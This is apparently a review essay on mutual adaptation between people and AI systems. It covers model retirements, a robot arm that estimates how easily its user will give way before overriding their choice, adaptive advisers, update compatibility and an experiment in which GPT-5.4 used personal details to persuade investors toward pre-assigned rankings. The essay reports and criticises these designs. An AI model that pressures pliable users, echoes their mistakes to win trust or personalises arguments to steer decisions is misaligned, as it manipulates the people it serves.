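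*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over an attachment rather than as a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That may be true of many protesters, but it doesn't fit those who described disrupted work. Their complaint can be reasonable even if GPT-5 was more capable. As *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out, the ways of working that people develop with one model may not transfer to another that can do the same job. The posts come from people upset enough to protest, so they can't show how common such losses were or how long they lasted.

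OpenAI responded by temporarily restoring GPT-4o for paying users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in the first 48 hours, recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement dates and short periods when both models are available. It proposes these measures mainly to ease emotional attachment, but they would also protect users' skills. During the overlap, users could run their old prompts on the new model and see which need rewriting, much as Jahani and colleagues did.

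OpenAI's latest change comes closer to this advice. The company will retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported the date a month ahead, when the new model was already rolling out. Users still protested, and some called the replacement inferior.

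A month is probably long enough to rewrite a few favourite prompts, but it may be too short for a business that relies on hundreds, or for a team that has built shared routines around the old model. Palm owners who learned Graffiti could use it for as long as their device worked, but what ChatGPT users learn about a model is useful only while OpenAI offers it. Companies can't be expected to run every old model forever. But they choose when to retire a model, and their users have to relearn, so companies should at least give users enough notice to test their work on the replacement.

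## A robot arm that estimates whether its user will give way

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested a robot arm that estimates how readily its user will adapt and uses the estimate to decide whether to do what the user asks.

These robot arms are meant to help people with limited use of their own arms. Steering one by joystick is slow and tedious, so in shared control the arm's software guesses what the user is reaching for and helps steer. Earlier systems assumed the user had chosen the right goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that users make mistakes, such as picking a grip that will let an object slip or stacking something heavy on something fragile. They wanted the arm to steer people away from such choices without losing their trust.

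### Three ways for the arm to respond

The experiment had 51 participants from the local community. Each sat at a joystick in front of a table with two bottles. After two practice runs, each participant said which bottle the arm should pick up first. The researchers then programmed the arm to treat the other bottle as the better goal, worth 11 points instead of 10. This simulated a situation where, for example, the chosen bottle was too heavy to lift.

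Each participant did the task three times with one of three policies. Under the first, the arm worked out which bottle the user wanted and helped them reach it. Under the second, it ignored the user and always went to the other bottle. Under the third, called mutual adaptation, it went to the other bottle if the user seemed likely to give way, and otherwise complied.

| Policy | Who ended up choosing the robot's bottle | Performance | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
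|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user | 2 of 17 changed goals at some point | Lowest | Not significantly different from mutual adaptation |
| Mutual adaptation | 9 of 16 on the last attempt, 12 of 16 at least once | In between | 3.94 |
| Ignore the user | Users had no say | 11 points every time | Significantly lower than mutual adaptation |

The differences in performance were statistically significant. Ratings of how well the person and robot had worked together followed the same pattern as trust, averaging 3.91 for mutual adaptation. Only one of the people who changed bottles gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

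Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that mutual adaptation improves performance while keeping trust high. But the bottle the user had chosen was worse only because the researchers had given the other one an extra point, so "better performance" means that more people ended up with a bottle they hadn't asked for. The experiment is good evidence that a robot arm can get people to change their minds, but it doesn't show that they benefit from doing so.

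The trust results also need some caution. The researchers report warning people in the first two groups in the table that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't mention warning the people whose arm ignored them. Those people may have trusted it less partly because its behaviour surprised them. With only 16 or 17 people in a group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference in trust between following the user and mutual adaptation.

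### How the arm decides whether to insist

The arm's program uses the bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. The model assumes that people react only to the last few steps of an interaction. When the person and the robot are following different plans, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability α and otherwise keeps to their own. The value of α measures the person's adaptability, from 0 for someone who never gives way to 1 for someone who gives way at once.

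The arm can't observe α directly. It also has to infer the user's goal, because people move joysticks imprecisely and a push straight ahead could be meant for either bottle. The program assigns a probability to each combination of goal and adaptability, using five possible values of α, and revises these probabilities after every input.

In a simplified example, the user's goal, the left bottle, is already known, and the program starts by treating all five values of α as equally likely. The arm moves right, and the user keeps pushing left. The program then multiplies the probability of each α by 1 − α, the chance that a user with that α would refuse to give way, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

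| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |

The program must then weigh reaching the better bottle against disagreeing with the user. In shared control only the arm moves anything, so a program rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues prevented this by subtracting a penalty, C (0.32 points in the experiment), for each step on which the arm appears to be heading for a different goal from the user's.

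Larger numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the better bottle is worth 10 points more, each step of disagreement costs 2, and the arm can't finish until the user agrees. Let N be the expected number of steps before the user gives way. There is always at least one step, and with probability 1 − α the user refuses and the wait begins again:

N = 1 + (1 − α)N, so N = 1/α

Insisting therefore loses the arm 2/α points on average. When α is above 0.2, this loss is smaller than the 10 points the arm gains, so it should insist with users above that level and yield to everyone else. The average loss is 4 points with a user whose α is 0.5 and 20 points with one whose α is 0.1.

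An arm that doesn't know α can apply the same threshold at each step. Insisting once more loses 2 points and gains 10 with a probability equal to the average α, so it is worth doing as long as that average is above 0.2. In the table, the average is 0.25 after one refusal and 0.17 after two, so the arm would insist twice and yield if the user refused both times. A user with an α of 0.75 would give way within those two steps 94 percent of the time, and one with an α of 0.25 would do so 44 percent of the time.

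Unlike the arm in this example, the real arm can reach a bottle while the user is still objecting. If the better bottle were only four steps away, the arm would lose at most 8 points and gain 10 by ignoring the user, so it would override even the most determined person unless the penalty were larger.

In the doctoral thesis *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) used simulated users to examine how large the penalty has to be. With penalties smaller than the experiment's 0.32, the arm ignored everyone. With penalties of 0.45 or more, it almost always did what the user wanted. A small change in the penalty, which the designer picks, therefore determines whether users have any influence over the arm. Nikolaidis suggests varying the penalty over the course of a task, or having the robot estimate the user's trust directly.

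The designer also chooses the arm's starting estimate for a new user. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) applied the model to a robot that people control through a web page, and set α to 1 at the start, so until a new user shows otherwise, the robot treats them as someone who will give way.

### Who gives way

Other experiments by the same group show more clearly who yields. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had 69 people in an online simulation carry a table out of a room with a robot called HERB. The robot could face the door, which gave its sensors a clear view of the exit, or face away from it. To encourage participants to prefer the worse position, the researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly towards it, and kept only those who preferred it.

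When the robot used mutual adaptation, 57 percent of people switched to its plan. Only 26 percent switched after cross-training, a method in which person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. A third group worked with a robot that never gave way. Everyone in that group had to switch to the robot's plan, because the table moved only when both sides agreed. They rated the robot less trustworthy than the mutual-adaptation group did.

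In a follow-up, 43 people did the task in two rounds. Those who initially trusted the robot more or were less confident in their own ability were more likely to give way in the first round. Everyone who gave way in the first round did so again in the second, while only 13 percent of those who had held firm changed their minds. The people who held firm came to trust the robot more after it complied with them, but this didn't make them more willing to follow it.

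Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, where the person and the robot each had to choose left or right. Of those who had held firm over the table, 79 percent did so again in the hallway. Some said they had seen the robot back down before. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Those who had given way over the table had never seen the robot back down, and half of them gave way again.

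### Whether the arm should try to change the user's mind

Under mutual adaptation, the robot lets people who resist keep their choice and keeps pressing those who seem likely to yield. But how easily people yield has little to do with how good their reasons are. In the table-carrying study, yielding easily was linked to trust and low self-confidence, and a person might also yield because they are polite or tired. Someone with a weak grip may stop pushing the joystick because it hurts, and the program would count this as adaptability. The program also cannot represent a user who simply changes their mind. If that user happens to switch to the robot's bottle, the estimate of α goes up, and the arm will insist more the next time they disagree.

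The trust ratings don't show whether this is acceptable, because people can trust a robot without agreeing to what it does, or even knowing that it was estimating how easily they would give in. In the bottle experiment, participants answered questions about whether the robot was trustworthy, responsive and reasonable, and whether it had worked towards "mutually agreed upon goals". They weren't asked whether they minded having their choice changed, or whether they would have agreed to this beforehand.

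Another problem is that the model assumes the robot judges the goals correctly. In the simplified example, suppose a right choice by the robot gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If the robot is right 80 percent of the time, getting its way is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6 points on average, and the threshold for insisting rises from 0.2 to 2/6, or about 0.33. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, getting its way is worth 2 points, and insisting is never worthwhile, even with someone who gives way at once. A robot that overestimates its judgement will therefore insist with people it should obey.

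Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in a summary paper that shares the thesis's title, describe the approach as a move from "leader-assistant" teamwork to "equal partners". A robot assistant tries to achieve what the person wants, while a robot partner has a goal of its own. The arm changes its behaviour too, so this is co-adaptation, but the arm is not an equal partner in the ordinary sense, because its ranking of the bottles never changes, whereas the person may come to think that the other bottle is better. The arm complies only when the expected loss from further disagreement is too great.

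Defenders of the design can reply that users do better at the task and can still refuse. If the left bottle is too heavy, a person who wants the table cleared is no worse off for being steered to the one on the right. Their goal is the same and only their method has changed, as when a Palm owner learned Graffiti. An arm that had information about the problem and silently helped them fail would be a poor assistant. People who feel strongly can also get their way by holding out for a few steps, which the ignoring policy doesn't allow.

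This is a good defence when the robot knows something the user doesn't and both want the same result. It fails when the user cares which bottle they get, for example if they want the left one because they are thirsty. The right to refuse is also worth little to people who don't know they have it. Participants heard that the robot might not follow their inputs, but not that it would comply if they persisted. In the hallway study, only the people who had already held out knew this. The designers could tell users at the start that the arm will do as they ask if they keep pushing. More people would probably refuse, and the performance score might fall, but there would be less doubt that those who gave way did so willingly.

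### Commands and explanations

A robot that can speak could also tell the user why it disagrees. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added speech to the table-carrying task and tested it online with 151 people. The new model gives each person a second probability, called compliance, of following a spoken command. The program then chooses at each step whether to turn the table or speak.

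| What the robot could say | People who gave way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than either alternative. The difference between 60 and 79 percent could be due to chance. These figures include people who gave way after a single disagreement, before the robot had said anything.

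Participants trusted the robot about as much when it gave a command as when it stayed silent. When the robot said it knew best, the researchers couldn't show that trust had held up and concluded that it had not, though failing to show that two ratings are equal doesn't prove that they differ. Comments such as "he thinks that he knows better than me" suggest why people might have been put off. The researchers then tried a firmer version, "I know the best way of doing the task", with 52 more people. Ninety percent gave way, not significantly more than before, and several still didn't believe the robot.

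"I know the best way" explains little because it gives no reason, though Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the comparison as one between telling people how to act and telling them why. The robot could instead explain that it can't see the door when it faces the other way, and the paper suggests testing a message like this. It also cites earlier research in which drivers preferred "There is an obstacle ahead" to a message about what the car was doing, and drove better with it. A driver can look up and see the obstacle, but the people carrying the table had no way to check whether the robot knew best.

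Some of those who heard the command thought of their own reason for it. One guessed, correctly, that the robot "wanted to see the doorway". Their willingness to assume that a command has a good reason makes commands effective but also risky, since people might obey a mistaken command just as readily. An explanation may well persuade fewer people, but it would still be better for an assistive arm, because a user who knows the reason can tell when it doesn't apply. If the arm says that the left bottle is too heavy, the user can answer that it is empty.

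### Letting people see what the robot can't do

People can also learn about a robot's limits by watching it fail. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues had 60 people on a university campus clear a table with a robot over three rounds. The person put cups in a blue bin and the robot put bottles in a red one. Participants knew the goal was to get as many objects as possible into the bins.

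They didn't know that the robot had two weaknesses. It couldn't detect a green bin in its path and would push the blue bin off the table, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle when that was full of water. The number of objects cleared depended on how the person allowed for these:

| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
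|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers compared two programs. One used the older assumption that a person who adapts takes on the robot's whole plan. It began with the nearer bottle, which usually meant losing the blue bin, and then tried both bottles in the second round, as if the person now knew about both weaknesses. But in one version of the experiment, six of the ten people in this group didn't empty the farther bottle in that round, because they had never seen the robot fail to lift it.

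The other program assumed that people learn only from what they have seen. It tried both bottles straight away, although it predicted that this would fail, so that the person would know what to do in the next two rounds. Teams with this program scored 42 percent higher when the robot had to infer what the person had learned, and 52 percent higher when the experimenter asked the person and told the robot.

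This adaptation is much easier to defend than the one in the bottle experiment. The robot's weaknesses were real, and the person had accepted the aim of the task and worked out for themselves what to do about the problem. They also came to understand the robot better, which would help them in other tasks. But the robot deliberately wastes a round, which is acceptable with a few cups on a table but not with someone's hot soup, where a spoken warning would be better.

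### Arms that show what they have understood

Several recent projects have returned to arms that follow the user's goal, and focus on helping the user see what the arm is doing. One reason is that people dislike robots they can't predict. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants steering a robot with one existing form of shared control felt unsafe because they couldn't anticipate its movements. The paper reports that the robot "seemed to have a mind of its own", and Nikolaidis and colleagues had earlier given a warning in almost the same words.

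In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of telling users what a robot arm was guessing. Twenty-five people used a joystick to shelve groceries and sort recycling, while the arm estimated which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In some trials, the arm gave no sign of its guess. In others, a tablet showed either a box around the guessed object or boxes around every object with a confidence score for each. In the rest, a voice named the object, either alone or with percentages.

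When the arm showed or announced its guess, its estimate came closer to what the person wanted, and people had to make fewer corrections. Giving them all the probabilities did not consistently help further. On the simple shelving task, 52 percent liked the full display best, but on the more cluttered sorting task only 16 percent did, while 48 percent preferred the single box. Only 8 percent preferred the assisting arm without feedback for shelving, and 4 percent for sorting.

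This is like a chatbot that states its assumption about a sales quarter. The person still has to correct mistakes, but can do so before the arm has gone far in the wrong direction. Other researchers are trying to do the same without a screen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the arm move so that the person can tell which of two boxes, 8 centimetres apart, it is heading for. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) adds signals of the robot's intent and tests them with people whose goal changes partway through, a case that the bounded-memory model handles badly.

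Users seem to like arms that help them with their own goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 people preferred an arm that inferred their goal and helped them reach it over two other kinds of assistance and over steering without help. The twelfth preferred to steer alone. The study didn't include an arm that tried to change the user's goal, so its result can't be compared directly with the 2017 findings.

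A display like Belsare and colleagues' would also be useful on an arm that sometimes disagrees with its user. When the 2017 arm moved right while the user pushed left, the user couldn't tell whether it had misread the joystick or had correctly inferred the user's choice and was heading for the other bottle anyway. A user who has been misread should push harder, but if the arm disagrees, the user may want to know why before deciding. The arm, in turn, can't tell whether a user who stops pushing has been persuaded or has just given up. A screen that showed "you want the left bottle, but it may be too heavy" and let the user confirm either choice would remove much of the doubt on both sides, and the arm would have less need to estimate how easily its user gives way.

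## AI teammates that adapt to their human partners

Many AI teammates only give advice and leave the decision to a person, as when a doctor reads a scan with software that marks possible tumours. On average, the person and the AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone, even though the person should be able to avoid this by following good advice and ignoring bad advice.

### Why teams fall short of their better member

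*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. These differences are in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

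The result depended on which of the two was better at the task. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When people were better, the team did better than either alone by 0.46. One study in the analysis shows both patterns, with an AI that was equally accurate at two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
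| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at the task reject good advice and accept bad advice.

Human-AI teams using more recent AI still do worse than the better of their two members working alone. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers built a set of AI agents that find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The analysis also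 leaves out work that has not been peer reviewed, which probably excludes most tests of the newest models.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier explanation, because a person with a separate job doesn't have to judge every piece of advice.

If only accuracy mattered, an organisation could let either the person or the AI decide alone, whichever was more accurate. But the law may require a human decision, or people may want one for ethical reasons. The person then has to learn when to rely on the AI, or designers have to fit the AI's advice to how people use it.

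### An adviser that agrees when the person is sure

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) tried fitting an AI's advice to the person receiving it. They started from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, even if they are wrong, and then ignore its advice when they need it.

In their model, a person who is sure of an answer keeps it. A person who is unsure follows the AI with probability 1 − d, where d is the share of the "sure" cases on which the AI disagrees with them. The team's error rate on the unsure cases is therefore:

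(1 − d) × the AI's error rate + d × the person's error rate

The more accurate the AI is on these cases, the more the team loses each time a disagreement on other cases makes the person less willing to listen to it.

Amin and colleagues compare three ways to design the AI. An aligned AI learns to give the answers that people give when they are sure. A complementary AI learns to be right in cases where people are unsure. An adaptive AI contains both models and chooses between them for each case.

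Suppose someone is sorting 100 photos. They are sure about 60 and get 54 of those right, and they are unsure about 40 and get 16 of those right, for a total of 70. With invented figures for each AI, the model gives these results:

| AI | Disagreement on sure photos | AI's correct answers on the 40 unsure photos | Team's correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0% | 14 | 54 + 14 = 68 |
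| Complementary | 30% | 32 | 54 + (0.7 × 32) + (0.3 × 16) = 81.2 |
| Adaptive | 0% | 32 | 54 + 32 = 86 |

This person does slightly worse with the aligned AI than alone, because they trust it completely on photos where it is less accurate than they are.

Ideally, an adaptive AI would use information about how sure the person is, but confidence is hard to observe. Amin and colleagues instead have the aligned and complementary models each produce an answer and a confidence score, and the system shows the answer with the higher score. The aligned model's score estimates how likely it is to match the person's answer, while the complementary model's score estimates how likely it is to be correct. The researchers prove that, if these estimates are accurate enough and a few other conditions hold, this method does almost as well as one that uses the person's actual confidence.

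They also derive a minimum for how much two models reduce errors compared with the best single model, using a simplified measure of error:

(2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D² / 2

Here α is the person's accuracy when sure, and p is the share of cases where they are sure. D is the distance between the two models' settings, and μ measures how quickly errors grow as a model moves away from its best settings. If people are right only half the time when they are sure, the guaranteed gain is zero. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when people are sure about half the cases, and falls to 0.09 when they are sure about a tenth of them.

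Amin and colleagues then tested the designs on photos of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise with confidence, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1 percent of the time.

| Type of AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
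| Behaviour-aware, a single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The adaptive AI produced the best team, but that team was still 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive AI alone. The complementary AI was much less accurate than the standard AI, but its team did slightly better than the standard AI's team. An AI's accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will help its human partner.

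No person worked with any of these systems. People labelled 500 photos in a pilot study, and the researchers used those labels to simulate human answers and confidence. They then simulated each team decision using the same rule about trust that they had used to design the AI. The results show that the adaptive AI works well if people behave as the model assumes, but the researchers did not test whether people do. They also stopped training each model early, when it was about as accurate as a human, so that the human partner could still contribute.

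A more serious problem is that the aligned model learns to repeat people's confident mistakes. In the photo example, the person is sure but wrong about six photos, and the adaptive AI gives the same wrong answer on all six. This is harmless under the model's assumption that a person who is sure will ignore the AI anyway. But a doctor who is sure that a scan is clear may look again if the software disagrees, which could save the patient.

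The agreement also gives people a false reason to trust the AI, since in those cases it is predicting their answers. Like the robot arm's estimate of how readily its user will give way, this design is meant to manage the person's reaction. It would be more honest to show the complementary model's answer with a reason, and to tell users how accurate that model is on each kind of photo. They could then base their trust on its record, although some would probably still dislike being contradicted.

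### How people adapt to AI teammates

People also adapt to their AI teammates. In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese report an experiment in which 60 participants adjusted to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed. They argue that designers have concentrated on making AI adapt to people and should also use people's ability to adapt.

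Some of this adaptation may outlast the teamwork. According to *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024), the language an AI uses in a team carries over into later conversations between the team's human members.

Much of the research on mutual adaptation is recent, and many of the studies are small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 reports, more than half of them from the previous four years. Several of the studies had ten participants or fewer. Researchers also used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, which makes their findings harder to compare.

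Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. They trained some AI players only with copies of themselves, so those players never had to adapt to a person. These players did very well when paired with their copies but much worse with human partners.

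In one kitchen with two pots, for example, the copies had settled on using only one, while people used both. The AI would wait for its partner to serve soup from the usual pot while the person was busy filling the other one. Either plan could have worked if both cooks had followed it. AI players that had trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of people's games, generally did better with real people.

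In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an AI to work with people without using recordings of human play. It practiced with a varied group of other AI players, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. When paired with people, it scored higher than AI players trained with copies of themselves or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

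A patient player could have learned to use only the first pot, but the only benefit would have been to suit the AI. As with speech recognisers, changing the system spared every new user from having to learn such a habit.

### When a more accurate AI makes the team worse

People learn where an AI makes mistakes as they work with it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that updating to a more accurate AI can therefore make a team less accurate.

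Suppose an AI reads 100 invoices, 80 printed and 20 handwritten. It gets every printed one right and every handwritten one wrong. Its user has noticed this, so they accept its readings of the printed invoices, read the handwritten ones themselves, and get 18 right. Together they get 98 right.

An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. It now reads all the handwritten invoices correctly but gets ten of the printed ones wrong. A user who keeps to the old routine will accept those ten errors and read the handwritten invoices unnecessarily. The team gets 70 printed and 18 handwritten invoices right, for a total of 88, ten fewer than before.

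Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the score is 70/80, or 87.5 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean the new version made no mistakes on cases the old one had handled correctly.

The user can recover if the new mistakes follow a visible pattern. If all ten are on invoices in a foreign currency, for example, the user can learn to check those. At the same 90 percent accuracy as before, they would get nine of the ten right, and the team would reach 99. Without such a pattern, the user can't tell which invoices to check, and accepting every answer would give 90 correct invoices, still eight fewer than with the old version. A less accurate AI can therefore be a better teammate if its mistakes are easier to predict.

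To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues change what the new version learns to minimise:

ordinary error + λ × error on cases the old version got right

With λ at zero, training does not account for what users have learned. A larger λ discourages new mistakes but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. The researchers found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates by themselves on three high-stakes prediction tasks.

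This is another reason to notify users before replacing a model. People whose prompts stop working can at least see that the pictures have changed, but the invoice user has no sign that anything is wrong. The developer can compare the two versions before release and tell users which cases have become less reliable, so that they don't have to find out from their own mistakes.

### What a simulated partner can show

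*Co-Alignment*, the paper that proposes that both partners adapt during a task, reports that a pair succeeded 85.5 percent of the time when both adapted and 70.3 percent when only the AI did. However, a neural network stood in for the human in both cases.

The two networks had to guide an AI through an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI could see only a three-by-three area, while the simulated human saw the whole map and sent short messages such as a direction or a number. To imitate human error, the program garbled about 5 percent of the messages. It also gave the simulated human a 10 percent chance of updating its code when it received a message or guidance.

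Even as a test of simulated partners, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation. For the baseline, the researchers fixed the simulated human's behaviour, but they also removed three components: one that developed a shared code, one that matched the two networks' internal representations, and one that acted as an instructor. Any of these could account for part of the 15-point difference. In separate tests with different settings, the best version succeeded only 15.6 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

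The method's safeguard also depends on the partner being a program. The safeguard measures how far the simulated human has moved from its original behaviour and penalises any change beyond a set limit. This requires the probability of every action before and after the change. Researchers can read those probabilities from a network but can only estimate them for a person, and the estimate would miss changes in what the person wants.

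The result may not carry over to people. In the Overcooked studies, an AI that did very well with artificial partners did badly with human ones.

### A theory of how people and AI settle into roles

In *Syncing Minds and Machines* (2026), Lu and Yan propose that people and AI in organisations come to work well together through "hybrid cognitive alignment", a process in which they gradually become compatible enough to anticipate and adapt to each other. According to the theory, this develops through repeated work, so managers can't simply design it in advance.

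Lu and Yan expect the process to differ with the kind of AI:

| Kind of AI | Kind of alignment that develops |
|---|---|
| Like a tool | Instrumental |
| Like an assistant | Contextualised |
| Like a rigid teammate | Prescribed |
| Like a teammate | Reciprocal |

The term "teammate" suggests that the person and the AI system adjust to a similar degree, but a system with fixed behaviour leaves more of the adjustment to the person.

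Yan gives a more practical account in Stevens Institute of Technology's *For Humans and AI to Work Well together* (2026). Yan describes shared expectations developing gradually as people learn how the AI tends to act, change how they work with it and adjust how much they trust it. These expectations cover what the AI is for, how to use it and when human judgement should take precedence. People do most of the adapting here, but Yan also asks developers to make systems that communicate their limits and help users learn, and advises companies to give staff training and time.

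This is a theory, not an experimental finding, but it could explain part of the gap that Vaccaro and colleagues found. If people need time to learn when to trust an AI, experiments that measure them too early will underestimate what the team could achieve. To test this, researchers could follow the same teams long enough to see whether the gap closes, then change the AI to see whether it reopens, as Bansal and colleagues' work suggests it might.

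Yan warns that dividing tasks between people and AI in advance works only when the tasks are stable and predictable. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI divided the work. Both claims can be true if most experiments use stable tasks, which seems likely. A company that uses AI to read invoices could then assign the handwritten ones to a person, as long as it reviewed the arrangement after every update.

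### Advice that adapts in order to persuade

An AI can also adapt to a person in ways that change what the person decides. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

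The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's choice. For half the participants, it linked its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income or stage of life. It also adapted its tone to the participant's personality for half of this group and half of the remaining participants. Neither kind of personalisation changed the recommendation or the evidence about the companies.

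| Kind of personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments linked to the person's life | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Tone matched to their personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |

The first difference was highly significant. The second could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Personal arguments also roughly doubled the odds that participants moved further towards the AI's ranking. The arguments had no detectable effect on how likely participants said they were to invest in each company, so they may have changed the order of people's preferences more than the strength.

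People who heard the personalised arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as significantly more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A company that monitored only those ratings would have missed the effect. Personalisation still had an effect even though participants could see that the AI was using information about them and its instructions required it to remind them regularly that the decision was theirs.

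Personal details can be a good reason to change a financial decision. Someone about to retire, for example, may sensibly prefer a safer company. But in this experiment the AI used participants' personal details to argue for whichever of six possible rankings the researchers had assigned. The details therefore made the arguments more persuasive without making the recommendation more suitable. Participants learned only afterwards that the ranking had been assigned in advance.

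Adapting the AI's style may have much less effect, and users may not like it. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot, designed for company rather than tasks. One version kept a friendly, moderately formal style. The other adjusted its style before each reply based on the user's last five messages, without telling the user.

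Users rated the adjusting chatbot as less adaptive than the steady one (3.74 versus 4.14 out of 5) and were less satisfied with it. Brandt and Wang suggest that frequent changes in style made it seem inconsistent. However, its style was not significantly closer to users' on average than the steady chatbot's was. The adjusting chatbot's style stayed about as close to users' as it began, while the steady chatbot's drifted away during the conversation. The steady chatbot may have mirrored its users without instructions, as ChatGPT does, so the study compares two ways of adapting more than it compares adapting with not adapting.

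Brandt and Wang also tested whether users felt closer to a chatbot if they could control its appearance. People who designed a picture for it reported more rapport than those who chose a ready-made one (3.96 compared with 3.53), but neither group differed significantly from people whose chatbot had no picture. The result is therefore only weak evidence that control brings people closer to a chatbot, because the ready-made pictures may instead have put people off.

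Control matters more when an AI gives advice, because the person may act on it. Rahman and colleagues recommend showing users what the AI is trying to achieve and how it uses their information, and letting them control the personalisation. People in the experiment noticed the personalisation and were still influenced by it, so disclosure alone is unlikely to be enough. An AI adviser could also show what it would recommend with and without the user's details. If the two recommendations match, the user can see that their details affected only how the AI argued for its recommendation.

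## Training people to give the feedback an algorithm expects

An algorithm that learns from people's choices receives only the option they picked. It infers what they want using a preference model, which is an assumption about how people's goals produce their choices. If the assumption is wrong, developers can look for a better one or teach people to choose in a way that matches the existing one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested ways of teaching people to do this.

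### How a wrong preference model misreads a goal

When the behaviour to be judged takes several steps, as with a robot or a car, people usually compare two short stretches of it, called segments. A person might judge a segment by what happened in it or by how sensible its decisions were. The most common preference model assumes that people judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards in the segment. Another assumes that they judge by regret, which measures how far the segment's choices fall short of the best ones:

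regret = best score possible from the start − (score in the segment + best score still possible from its end)

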